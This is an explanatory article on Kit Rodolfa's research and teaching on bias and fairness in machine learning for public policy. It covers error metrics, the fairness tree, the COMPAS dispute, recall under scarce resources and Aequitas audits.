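# Kit Rodolfa's teaching and writing on bias and fairness in machine learning for public policy

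## Kit Rodolfa and the problem of allocating scarce help

Kit Rodolfa is a data scientist who works on machine learning for public policy, in which agencies use models trained on past records to help decide whom to contact, inspect or support. He is Principal Research Scientist at Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). He was previously a senior research scientist at the Data Science and Public Policy Lab, which moved from the University of Chicago to Carnegie Mellon University. He wrote "Bias and Fairness", a chapter in the second edition of the textbook *Big Data and Social Science*, with Pedro Saleiro and Rayid Ghani. He has done nearly all his work on the subject with others, most often Ghani, a Carnegie Mellon professor.

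Rodolfa's work belongs to algorithmic fairness, the study of whether a model's mistakes fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Much of the public debate about it concerns punishment, such as the use of risk predictions in bail and sentencing. Rodolfa and his co-authors have mostly studied programs that offer help but cannot reach everyone who needs it. They argue that an agency should choose a fairness goal at the start of such a project, measure progress towards it and adjust the system when it falls short, a practice that can be called equity-aware design.

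### Career

Rodolfa came to policy from the natural sciences. His Stanford RegLab staff profile, *Kit Rodolfa*, lists degrees in physics and chemistry from Harvey Mudd College, an MPhil in chemistry from Cambridge, and a PhD in stem cell biology and a master's in public policy from Harvard. In an interview RegLab published to welcome him, he recalled that his daily laboratory work felt far removed from any eventual medical use, and that he began taking policy classes as an escape from it. In one economics class he recognized the mathematics of his old physics courses under new names.

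Rodolfa then interned in analytics at the Democratic National Committee before joining the analytics team of Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. He later directed digital analytics for the White House Office of Digital Strategy and was chief data scientist of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. He also led the first data science work at Devoted Health, a health care company.

At Chicago and Carnegie Mellon he worked on projects with public agencies, helped develop courses for machine learning and policy students, and helped run the Data Science for Social Good fellowship, a summer program that Ghani founded. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues noted in *Case Study* (2020) that the group's collaboration with Los Angeles had moved from Chicago to Carnegie Mellon by January 2020. The slides for his talk *Responsible AI to Benefit Society* (2022) still carry a Carnegie Mellon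 address. Stanford RegLab welcomed him as Research Director in a *News* item posted on 25 April 2023, though he may have started on a different day. His later work there is more about the rules for government use of AI. In April 2024 RegLab announced guidance to the federal government on responsible use of AI, which he had drafted with Daniel Ho, Jennifer Pahlka and three others.

In the same interview, he said he had settled between research and practice because projects with agencies quickly show where published methods do not fit, and those gaps lead to the next research questions. His fairness work follows that pattern. By the late 2010s, researchers had proposed many definitions of a fair model, several of which conflicted, and an official with room for 150 people in a program needed to know which one to use.

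### More people in need than places

In this literature, an intervention is whatever a program does to or for a selected person, such as a food subsidy, a social worker's visit, or a night in detention. A resource-constrained program can provide its intervention to only a small part of the people who need it. Agencies have long chosen who receives it on a first-come, first-served basis, by a caseworker's judgment, or by a simple rule such as the number of past arrests.

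An agency can also use a model to choose. The data team trains the model on several years of past records to find what distinguished the people who later had the outcome of concern, such as a return to jail or a dropped school year. The model then gives each person on the current rolls a risk score, an estimate of how likely that person is to have the outcome. The agency fills its places in order, starting with the highest score. One of Rodolfa's slides shows fifteen people recently released from jail, ranked from a score of 0.95 down to 0.12, with mental health outreach for those at the top. The cutoff, or threshold, is the score of the last person to get a place, so it drops if the budget grows.

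Computer scientists call this a "top k" problem, where k is the number of places. In the group's projects, staffing and money determined k. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) describes four such settings. Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people in a four-month window. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out among roughly 300,000 in one part of the country. Housing inspectors in San Jose, California, had more than 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties on their roster and could not visit them all in a year. The fourth setting was a hypothetical program, based on public data from the school crowdfunding site DonorsChoose, that could advise 1,000 fundraising projects in two months.

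Ranking people by risk assumes that those at highest risk will benefit from the help. A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, not how much the help would change it, so the program may be able to do little for the person ranked first. In the Los Angeles case study, Rodolfa and colleagues stated that they were assuming the extra attention would benefit the people selected, and wrote that any working program should test this regularly.

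### Counting the errors

Once the agency has set its cutoff, each person falls into one of four groups. A true positive is someone the model selects who is in need, and a false positive is someone it selects who is not. A false negative is someone in need who doesn't get a place, and a true negative is someone not in need who doesn't get one. In an invented example, an agency has 1,000 people on its rolls, 100 of whom are in need, and 50 places to fill. Of the 50 people its model selects, 30 are in need.

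| | In need | Not in need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 50 |
| Not selected | 70 (false negatives) | 880 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the measures that matter for the fairness debate are calculated from this table, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
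| Prevalence | Share of the whole group that truly has the need | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Precision | Share of selected people who truly have the need | 30 / 50 | 60% |
| False discovery rate | Share of selected people whom the model selected wrongly | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Recall | Share of people in need whom the model selects | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| False negative rate | Share of people in need whom the model misses | 70 / 100 | 70% |
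| False positive rate | Share of people not in need whom the model wrongly selects | 20 / 900 | 2.2% |
| False omission rate | Share of unselected people who should have had a place | 70 / 950 | 7.4% |

Precision and the false discovery rate add up to one, as do recall and the false negative rate. The same 20 wrongly selected people make up 40% of the 50 people selected (the false discovery rate) but only 2.2% of the 900 who had no need (the false positive rate). An analyst could honestly report either figure, but the two would leave very different impressions.

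The model's accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people it classed correctly, is 91% here, but a model that selected nobody would have an accuracy of 90%. The researchers therefore judge a model by its precision among the k people selected. A lottery for the 50 places would have a precision of about 10%, the prevalence, so this model does six times as well as chance.

When the number of places is fixed, precision determines recall and accuracy. If t is the number of true positives, precision is t/50, recall is t/100 and accuracy is (850 + 2t)/1,000, so improving one improves all three. Rodolfa and colleagues made this point about top k problems in general. Recall can't exceed 50%, because even a perfect model could select only 50 of the 100 people in need.

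Real programs are much closer to the extreme. The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office wanted to prepare individual social service plans for people likely to come back with a new misdemeanor case, and its staff could plausibly handle 150. The records Rodolfa and colleagues used for January 2017 covered 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or booking. Over the next six months, 18,374 of them (4.4%) had a new one. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 did, a precision of 73%; a random draw would have found about seven. Recall, the share of all 18,374 who were among the 150 selected, was only 0.6%. No model could have raised it above 0.8% by selecting just 150 people.

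At that scale, some of the measures stop being useful for comparing groups. Taking 109 people out of the 18,374 barely changes the population left behind, so the false omission rate is 4.40%, against a prevalence of 4.42%. A gap in this rate between two groups would mostly reflect the gap in their need, and the agency could do almost nothing about it with 150 places. The false negative rate has a milder problem. If a program reaches 0.8% of the people in need in one group and 0.4% in another, the false negative rates are 99.2% and 99.6%, which look nearly the same. Recall makes it clear that people in need in the first group are twice as likely to be reached. This is a large part of why the research group usually compares recall when the program is small and the intervention is a form of help.

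### One model, two groups

Suppose the 1,000 people belong to two groups of 500, A and B, each with 50 people in need. The totals stay the same, but the model's list includes 35 members of group A and 15 of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| In need | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 35 | 15 |
| True positives | 21 | 9 |
| False positives | 14 | 6 |
| False negatives | 29 | 41 |
| True negatives | 436 | 444 |
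| Accuracy | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 42% | 18% |
| False negative rate | 58% | 82% |
| False positive rate | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| False omission rate | 6.2% | 8.5% |

A person in need has a 42% chance of a place in group A but only an 18% chance in group B. An official who checked only accuracy and precision would miss this gap. Selected people are equally likely to be in need whichever group they come from. Rodolfa and colleagues express such a gap as the ratio of one group's recall to a reference group's. Here the ratio is 0.43, where 1 would mean parity.

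Within any group, recall equals precision multiplied by the number of places the group receives and divided by the number of its members in need. For the population as a whole, the number of places is fixed, so precision and recall rise and fall together. Within a group, the number of places depends on the scores, which here gave group A 35 places and group B 15, so equal precision does not guarantee equal recall. A plausible cause of the imbalance is thinner records on group B, which give the model less information and lead it to assign middling scores to group B's members in need. An agency could respond with group-specific thresholds, using a lower cutoff for group B and a higher one for group A while keeping the total at 50. The effect on precision depends on how many people in need are just below the old cutoff.

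The best-known real case of similar precision with unequal errors is COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which the news organization ProPublica examined in 2016. As Rodolfa and colleagues summarize ProPublica's findings, precision was similar across racial groups, but the false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice that for white defendants, and the false negative rate for white defendants was roughly twice that for Black defendants. When a high score can lead to detention, the people harmed are those wrongly labeled high risk, whereas in a program that offers help, the harm falls mainly on the people it misses. The choice of fairness measure therefore has to depend on what the intervention does.

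### The works and their readers

The earliest of the works is Aequitas, an open-source toolkit that Saleiro, Rodolfa, Ghani and colleagues released in 2018. It compares a model's errors across groups, for analysts and policymakers who need to audit a model. In January 2020, Rodolfa, Erika Salomon, Lauren Haynes, Iván Higuera Mendieta, Jamie Larson and Ghani presented the Los Angeles case study at the main academic conference on fairness in computing. Larson ran the City Attorney's unit that was to use the model.

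The teaching material dates from about the same time. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani's chapter appeared in 2020 in *Big Data and Social Science*, which Routledge describes on its page for the book as a text for graduate students, social scientists and policy practitioners. The book grew out of classes for people who produce official statistics. According to the preface on the Coleridge Initiative's site for the book, those classes had trained more than 450 people since the first edition. Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab ran in the spring and fall of 2020, according to its course page, *Data Analysis / Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab* (2020). Saleiro, Rodolfa and Ghani also prepared a hands-on tutorial that year, *Dealing with Bias and Fairness in Data Science Systems*, for people who already build such systems.

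Two research papers then extended the argument beyond Los Angeles. Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Ghani posted their study of the four settings in December 2020, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2021. They challenged the common assumption among machine learning researchers that a fairer model must be less accurate. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021), by Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, compares techniques for reducing bias and is more relevant to practitioners choosing among them. Rodolfa alone gave the 2022 talk, in which he drew five lessons from the projects. One is that fairness is a property of the whole system, including what staff do with the model's list.

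## The textbook chapter: where bias enters and which errors to compare

The "Bias and Fairness" chapter in the second edition of *Big Data and Social Science* teaches teams to decide first what they want a program to achieve for different groups of people, and then to look for a statistic that fits that goal. If they start with the statistics, they have no way to choose between them when the results conflict.

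Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani list four things people might mean by a fair bail model. Each definition makes a different quantity equal across racial groups: the number of people wrongly denied bail, a person's chance of being wrongly denied bail, the share of people in jail who should not be there, or the chance that someone who should go free is denied bail. Reasonable people defend each definition, and a model generally can't satisfy all four.

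The three researchers leave the choice of fairness definition to a discussion among data scientists, officials and the people whom the decisions will affect, since nothing in the data settles it. They expect data scientists to take part because officials need their help to see what each idea of fairness means as a measurement. Agreement in the abstract is hard to reach, so they suggest bringing preliminary results that show the trade-offs each definition would involve. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief that Rodolfa co-wrote, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) similarly told lawmakers that putting a principle such as "fairness" into practice is not value-neutral.

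Sometimes the law already determines what to compare. US civil rights law forbids excluding people from job or housing opportunities because of their race or sex, so for job advertisements the relevant comparison is who sees them. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani describe an experiment in which advertisers set broad targets on Facebook, but the platform showed a lumberjack job to an audience that was more than 90% male and a janitor's job to one that was more than 75% female. Comparing error rates would miss this problem because the legal issue is representation.

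### Four sources of bias

The chapter traces bias to the sample, the labels, the data pipeline and the way people use the model.

Sample bias arises when the training records don't represent the people or places the model will be used on. If a city trains a model of restaurant health violations only on inspections that followed complaints, the model may predict poorly for restaurants nobody complains about. The city could collect the missing data by trying randomized inspections. The problem is harder to fix for bail decisions, because courts see only how the people they release behave.

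Label bias occurs when errors in the recorded outcome differ between groups. The chapter's example is a study of reoffending that uses new arrests to measure new crimes. Where police patrol one group more heavily, its members are arrested more often for the same conduct, and a model trained on those arrests rates them as riskier.

Pipeline bias comes from how analysts handle the data. They often link a person's records across agencies by name, which works less well for women who changed their names on marriage and for Hispanic people with multi-part surnames. A woman whose earlier records fail to link appears to have no history, so a model that predicts need from past contacts may rank her too low. Removing race or sex from the data doesn't guarantee fair results, because other fields correlate with them.

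Application bias enters after the model has made its predictions. For example, a health agency might correctly identify the people most likely to develop diabetes but offer them a preventive treatment that works much better for people of one genetic background. The treatment could then widen the gap in diabetes rates even though the predictions were accurate.

The error measures in the rest of the chapter capture only part of this bias, because they compare predictions with recorded labels for people in the sample. A model that predicts arrests with equal error rates across groups would pass an audit based on these measures, even if its error rates for predicting crimes were very unequal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) reject most of the measures the chapter teaches, but they agree on this point and call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle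 in the field.

### The fairness tree

Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani drew a decision diagram, the fairness tree, to structure the discussion of goals. Under it, a team should look at false positives if the intervention is punitive, such as denying bail, and at false negatives if it is assistive, such as a food subsidy. The team then has to decide whose chances of suffering such an error it wants to make equal.

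| Intervention | People whose chances should be equal | Measure to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive | Everyone in the group | False positives divided by group size |
| Punitive | People who receive the punishment | False discovery rate |
| Punitive | People who don't deserve it | False positive rate |
| Assistive | Everyone in the group | False negatives divided by group size |
| Assistive | People who receive no help | False omission rate |
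| Assistive | People in need | False negative rate |
| Assistive, with few places | People in need | Recall |

The choice also depends on what an agency can measure. A food subsidy changes how well its recipients eat, so an agency can often measure need more reliably among families who don't get it. That favors the false omission rate, provided the program is large enough to reach much of the need.

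The tree narrows the choice of which errors to compare but doesn't settle it, because its first branch is harder to apply in most agencies than on paper. Jailing an innocent person is a grave harm, but so is releasing someone who then commits a crime. A subsidy that goes to families who don't need it wastes money and may bring a political backlash. In theory, an agency could assign a weight to each kind of error and each gap between groups, then add everything up. The three researchers consider that infeasible in most cases and recommend discussing and comparing several models and settings instead.

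### The jail example

Measures within the punitive branch can still conflict, as the chapter shows with invented numbers. In one case, Group A has 10,000 members and Group B has 30,000. Each has 100 people in jail, of whom 10 are innocent in Group A and 30 in Group B. The wrongly jailed make up 0.1% of each group, but they are 10% of Group A's prisoners and 30% of Group B's, a difference the prisoners themselves could notice.

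A second example removes that gap and produces a worse one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| In jail | 100 | 300 |
| Innocent people in jail | 10 | 30 |
| Guilty people not in jail | 900 | 0 |
| Innocent people in the whole group | 10 | 2,730 |
| Innocent prisoners as a share of the group | 1% | 1% |
| False discovery rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 1.1% |

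In both groups, a randomly chosen member has a 1% chance of being an innocent prisoner, and one prisoner in ten is innocent. But Group A has only ten innocent members, and all of them are in jail, so an innocent person in Group A is about 90 times as likely to be jailed as one in Group B.

The example is deliberately extreme, with 99% of Group A guilty and 9% of Group B. This difference in prevalence is why the groups compare differently on the two measures. The share of a group that is innocent and jailed equals the group's false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group that is innocent. When the innocent shares differ, both measures can be equal across groups only if the system jails no innocent people.

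Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many people are innocent. When the labels are too poor for that, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani think it may make more sense to compare false positives relative to group size.

### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

The same conflict drove the dispute over COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the journalists followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. They counted any score above "low" as high risk and any new arrest as reoffending. The chapter reports these rates:

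| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 28% |
| False discovery rate | 41% | 37% |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. Northpointe, the company that built COMPAS, responded by citing the third row, which shows that a high-risk label was wrong about equally often for both groups, and slightly less often for Black defendants.

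Both sides had their sums right. To see why the rows pull apart, take a group of n people with prevalence p. The number of true positives is n × p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. Among the people the model labels high risk, there are FDR/(1 − FDR) false positives for every true positive, where FDR is the false discovery rate. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the n × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate, FPR:

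FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017) published this relation in terms of precision in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If two groups have different prevalence and the same false discovery rate, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. With ProPublica's counts, the formula gives false positive rates of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants, as in the table.

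The factors also show that prevalence explains most of the gap. If COMPAS had had the same false discovery and false negative rates in both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, compared with the actual ratio of 1.9. The rest of the gap arose mainly because the score correctly flagged 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white reoffenders. The difference in prevalence made some imbalance unavoidable, but the score and the cutoff determined its size and which error rates differed. Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance remained even at the higher cutoff that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

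The false discovery rate row is less reliable than the other two. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, but it makes high-risk labels look more accurate than they were. If those two rates stay fixed, the formula gives an overall false discovery rate of about 48% at the corrected reoffending rate, compared with 39% from ProPublica's counts. The measures still conflict after the correction, because the conflict requires only a difference in prevalence between groups.

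### Recall when places are scarce

When an assistive program is very small, Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani recommend comparing groups by recall, the share of people in need who get help. The false negative rate, the share who are missed, would be a natural measure for an agency that cares about people in need. But in a program this small it is close to 100% for every group, even when people in need in one group are twice as likely to get help as those in another.

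They then offer two ways to use recall. An agency can aim for equal recall, so that a family in need has the same chance of help in every group. If the agency believes that past injustice caused the difference in need between groups, it can go further and set each group's recall in proportion to the prevalence of need in that group.

The two rules can lead to quite different programs. Suppose Group A has 2,000 families, 200 of them in need, and Group B has 1,000 families, 300 of them in need. Suppose too that the program can reach 110 needy families in all and that its help always works.

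| | Group A | Group B | Rate in B divided by rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| In need at the start | 200 (10%) | 300 (30%) | 3.0 |
| Reached under equal recall | 44 (22% of those in need) | 66 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Still in need afterwards | 156 (7.8%) | 234 (23.4%) | 3.0 |
| Reached under recall in proportion to prevalence | 20 (10% of those in need) | 90 (30%) | 3.0 |
| Still in need afterwards | 180 (9%) | 210 (21%) | 2.3 |

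Equal recall lowers need by the same proportion in both groups, so Group B remains three times as badly off. The proportional rule narrows the ratio to about 2.3, but 24 needy families in Group A lose the help they would have had under equal recall. A needy family in Group A is then a third as likely to get help as one in Group B. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani call the proportional rule a rule of thumb they have used themselves, and write that no choice here is right in theory.

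The proportional rule also requires more accurate data. The number of needy families reached rises with the square of prevalence, because prevalence determines both how many families are in need and what share of them the program aims to reach. An agency that overestimates need in one group will therefore overshoot on both. The result also depends on how well the help works. If it worked for only half the families it reached in Group B, the ratio would fall only to 2.8 under the proportional rule and would rise to 3.4 under equal recall.

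### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to comparing error rates at all. They would have an agency estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and apply one cutoff to everybody. For pretrial detention, the right cutoff is the cost of detaining a person divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the cutoff is 25%. Error rates will then differ between groups whose risk is distributed differently, even though the court holds every defendant to the same standard.

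In one hypothetical town, 80 of 100 defendants have a 10% risk of reoffending and 20 have a 50% risk. In a neighboring town, the split is 50 and 50. A court that detains everyone with a risk above 25% detains 20 people in the first town and 50 in the second, and half of those detained in each town would have reoffended. The expected false positive rate is 12% in the first town and 36% in the second, while the expected false negative rates are 44% and 17%. The error rates differ in the same way as in COMPAS, even though this court knows everyone's risk exactly and treats people with equal risk the same.

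Equalizing false positive rates also harms people. For the Broward defendants, Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that it would require replacing the single 25% cutoff with one of 17% and one of 31%. Their text assigns the 17% cutoff to Black defendants, but their argument only works if it applies to white defendants. Courts would then detain white defendants whose risk was too low to justify it, and release Black defendants whose likely victims would often live in the same communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel also equalized the rates by deliberately blurring Black defendants' risk scores until they were barely better than chance, which makes the measure a poor guide for a court because it can improve when predictions get worse.

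The chapter doesn't answer this directly, but its treatment of scarcity suggests an answer. The argument for a single cutoff works best where an agency can act on everyone above it. With 110 places for 500 needy families, the cutoff only marks where the money ran out, and the agency has to decide how to divide too few places among the families. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that under such limits policymakers might give priority to certain groups. In 2023, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. The new version's basic case for a single cutoff assumes no budget limit, and a separate section covers the trade-offs a limit creates.

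Equal recall can therefore be a goal for distributing help even where a gap in recall would be poor evidence of discrimination. If the two towns ran a support program with the same cutoff, a person in need would have a 56% chance of getting help in the first and an 83% chance in the second. An official may want to close that gap even though unfair treatment didn't cause it. Closing it would be expensive, since the next people on the first town's list have only a 10% chance of being in need. The objection still holds against treating a gap in recall, by itself, as proof that a model is biased.

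### Whom to count and what to observe

Each of these rates also depends on who is in the denominator. An agency that studies its past applicants might find that it reaches half of the needy applicants in each group. If every needy family in Group A applies but only half of those in Group B do, recall among all needy families is 50% in Group A and 25% in Group B. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani leave open whether the relevant population is the applicants, the people who would apply if they knew of the program, or the public at large. An agency may need new data to find out who is missing from its records.

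Errors are harder to measure once the program starts. When a family eats better after receiving a subsidy, the agency can't tell whether the subsidy helped or the family would have recovered anyway, so it no longer knows how many families were in need. Similarly, a court can't observe whether the people it detains would have fled or reoffended, so it can't calculate its false discovery rate. An agency can avoid this problem for a while by running the model alongside its existing process, without acting on the scores, and recording what happens.

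## The Carnegie Mellon course and the hands-on tutorial

The chapter's advice is easier to accept than to follow with a real dataset and a deadline. Rodolfa and Ghani taught Carnegie Mellon's Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab in the fall of 2020. Students in the course had to apply the chapter's advice to models they had built themselves.

### The Machine Learning for Public Policy Lab

Ghani and Rodolfa required students to know Python and to have taken graduate courses in machine learning, and recommended some experience with databases and remote machines, according to the course page for that term, *10718, 94889* (2020). They planned to teach students how to use the standard methods on a public problem, from defining it to recommending what an agency should do, rather than teach the methods again.

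Classes met online because of the pandemic. Eighteen teams worked on four problems, which the instructors labeled Schools, Turnout, Bills and EPA, and each team had its own fifteen-minute check-ins with an instructor. The teams' work ran alongside the lectures:

| Weeks | Topics in class | Work on the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Goals and scope, getting and linking data, exploring it, baselines | Understanding the problem and the data |
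| 4–5 | Building a pipeline, preparing variables, missing data | A first working version from start to finish |
| 6–9 | Performance measures, validation, common mistakes | Better variables, more models |
| 10–11 | Interpreting models | Interpreting the team's own models |
| 12–13 | Bias and fairness | Final choice of model and its effect on disparities |
| 14–15 | Causality, field validation, presentations | Final report and the design of a field trial |

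The baseline in week 3 was whatever the agency would do without a model, such as following a caseworker's rule. Validation in week 6 was temporal, meaning that a team trained its model on records up to a certain date and tested it on what happened afterwards. If the team shuffled the records instead, the model could learn from cases later than the ones it was predicting, and its test results would look too good. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, defend both methods and argue that a model has to beat the organization's current practice rather than an ideal. The same comparison is useful for fairness, since a first-come, first-served list may leave wider gaps between groups than a model does.

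Ghani and Rodolfa introduced equity in the first week, as a goal to balance against efficiency and effectiveness. The lectures on bias and fairness came much later, on 17 and 24 November, for a practical reason: a team can't compare a model's errors across groups until it has a model. But by then the teams had already submitted their proposals, their lists of variables and the measures they would use to select a model. A team that discovered in the fairness lectures that its outcome variable was biased had three weeks, including Thanksgiving week, to address it before final presentations began on 8 December. The schedule fits awkwardly with the instructors' own argument that fairness should shape a project from the start, and a lot depended on how seriously teams took the discussion in week 1.

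The project accounted for 65% of the grade: 20% for the final report and code, 15% for weekly assignments, 10% each for the proposal and final presentation, 7.5% for the midterm presentation and 2.5% for reviews of other teams' work. Attendance, quizzes, a data-loading exercise and feedback forms made up the remaining 35%. Fairness had no separate mark, but teams in later terms had to include a bias audit in the final report, and graders checked whether they had chosen the right measure and the right groups for their problem.

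### The KDD tutorial

Saleiro, Rodolfa and Ghani taught the fairness material as a standalone tutorial at KDD, a data mining conference that met online in summer 2020. In *Dealing with Bias and Fairness in Data Science Systems* (2020), they complained that most research on the subject was theoretical or used a very limited set of applications and datasets, while people building real systems lacked training materials, methods and tools.

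Saleiro had already taught a similar session at a Python conference in Germany. Saleiro (2019) set out its steps in *Fairness in decision making with AI*. Participants would define a fairness goal, weigh it against efficiency and effectiveness, and select a measure that fits it. They would then build models, choose one that meets the goal, check that the resulting system is fair, and keep monitoring it once an agency is using it. The 2020 tutorial covered definitions and measures, case studies, audits with Aequitas and ways of reducing bias. The three presenters wanted participants to treat fairness as a primary measure when building, selecting and validating models, and to let the intervention and its setting guide their choices.

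### How an Aequitas audit works

*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presented the toolkit as an addition to the usual workflow, because auditing for bias was not yet standard practice. The user supplies a table with one row per person or case. *ML Fairness Tools in Education* explains that the table must have a column named "score" for the model's prediction and one named "label_value" for the actual outcome. Other columns give the groups to compare, such as race, sex or age band.

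The user then picks a reference group for each attribute. Aequitas calculates the error measures for every group and divides each group's figure by the reference group's. The last setting is a tolerance, τ, between 0 and 1. A group passes on a given measure if

τ ≤ (group's rate / reference group's rate) ≤ 1/τ

A common choice for τ is 0.8, which follows a US rule of thumb for spotting discrimination in hiring. The ratio then has to be between 0.8 and 1.25.

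In a problem that Ghani (2025), in *10718*, gave a later class, an imaginary expert hired by DonorsChoose, the school crowdfunding site, can review 10% of newly posted projects and help teachers improve them. About a third of all projects miss their funding goal, and the model should find the ones most likely to do so. In the invented example below, teachers post 1,000 projects, of which 330 would fail without help, and the model selects 100.

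| | High-poverty schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that would fail | 200 | 130 |
| Failing projects the model selects | 30 | 26 |
| Recall | 15% | 20% |

With the other schools as the reference group, the recall ratio is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. The model fails the audit because a struggling project at a high-poverty school is only three-quarters as likely to get the expert's help as one at another school. If group-specific thresholds raised the number of correct selections at high-poverty schools from 30 to 34 and lowered it at the other schools from 26 to 22, recall would be about 17% in both groups and the model would pass.

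Exchanging a single correct selection, so that the counts become 31 and 25, would raise the ratio to 0.81 and the model would pass. With counts this small, a team should read the ratio alongside the counts, preferably over several time periods. The original model would pass an audit of false negative rates, where the ratio is 0.85 / 0.80 = 1.06.

With more than two groups, whether a model passes can also depend on which group is the reference. If three groups have recall of 20%, 17% and 15%, the lowest group fails against the highest, with a ratio of 0.75. Against the middle group, the other two have ratios of 1.18 and 0.88, and both pass. An analyst could therefore get a passing result without changing the model, so it makes sense to choose the measure, the reference group and the tolerance before seeing any results.

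Aequitas needs only predictions and outcomes, not access to the model. *Fairness in KI-Systemen* (2023) therefore recommends it for outside auditors as well as developers, and contrasts it with AI Fairness 360, which can also alter the data or the model to reduce bias. *The Right Tool for the Job* (2022) describes audits at several points in a project: when a team is comparing candidate models to select one, just before an agency starts using a system, and during a limited trial.

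### The case for learning by practice

In *A Clinical Approach to Training Effective Data Scientists* (2019), Rodolfa, De Unánue, Gee and Ghani explained why they teach this way. They argued that existing degrees leave out much of what a working data scientist must master, and that graduates have to hope to learn it in their first years on the job. They proposed a degree program centered on practical experience and modeled on the medical residency, in which new doctors treat patients under supervision. They drew on what they had learned from a master's program at Chicago, the Data Science for Social Good fellowship and the Coleridge Initiative's classes for government staff. In 2021, Rodolfa and Ghani published another paper on training data scientists.

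The argument seems especially strong for fairness. Students can learn the formula for recall in an hour-long lecture, but to decide whether recall is the right metric to compare, they need to know what the program does, who is missing from its records and what its managers would accept. Those questions rarely come up when students work with a dataset that someone else has already cleaned.

The main objection to apprenticeship, made in *Perspective on Data Science* (2021), is that it is arguably the most inefficient way to teach and too hard to scale to meet demand. The paper grants that one-on-one attention from a mentor is valuable, and that apprenticeship may be the best way to pass on specific skills for a particular setting. For everything else, it argues, data scientists should draw general lessons from their experience and teach them in a classroom, as statisticians do.

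The Policy Lab was a compromise between the two, with lectures for general lessons and teams for practice, but it still took a lot of the instructors' time. One fifteen-minute check-in with each of the 18 teams took four and a half hours, on top of lectures and grading. Experienced students can do some of this work. *The DataSquad Experiment* (Lackie, Pickens and Coyier, 2025) describes a program at Carleton College in which undergraduates work on data projects for real clients and mentor one another. UCLA and other colleges have adopted the model. It may be harder to use for fairness decisions, because a student mentor is unlikely to have experience with many agencies.

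None of this measures whether the teaching works. Rodolfa and his three co-authors relied on their experience of running programs and acknowledged that much remained to be learned about how best to train data scientists. Students in the 2020 course filled in weekly feedback forms, from which instructors can learn what is confusing but not what students do differently two years later. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would give the same flawed model to graduates of the course and to similar data scientists who had not taken it, then compare which problems each group found and what they recommended.

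### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

Studies of people who already use these tools give some indirect evidence. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reviews several. In one, Richardson and colleagues interviewed 20 machine learning practitioners about toolkits that included Aequitas and concluded that the tools should support more kinds of models, be easier to use, and fit more easily into daily work. In another, which interviewed 11 practitioners, participants asked for better teaching materials inside the toolkits and saw a need to work with colleagues who understood the legal, ethical and business sides of a decision. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) cites a 2022 interview study by Deng and colleagues, who found that practitioners often had trouble fitting toolkits into their existing workflows.

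These findings support the premise of the course and the tutorial, that giving people software is not enough, but they are weaker evidence that the teaching works. The samples are small, and even a larger study in the same 2025 review covered only 33 practitioners, in ten teams at three organizations. Interviews show what people say they need, but not whether data scientists who ask for more training produce better audits after getting it. Much of the research also concerns industry rather than public programs with limited resources.

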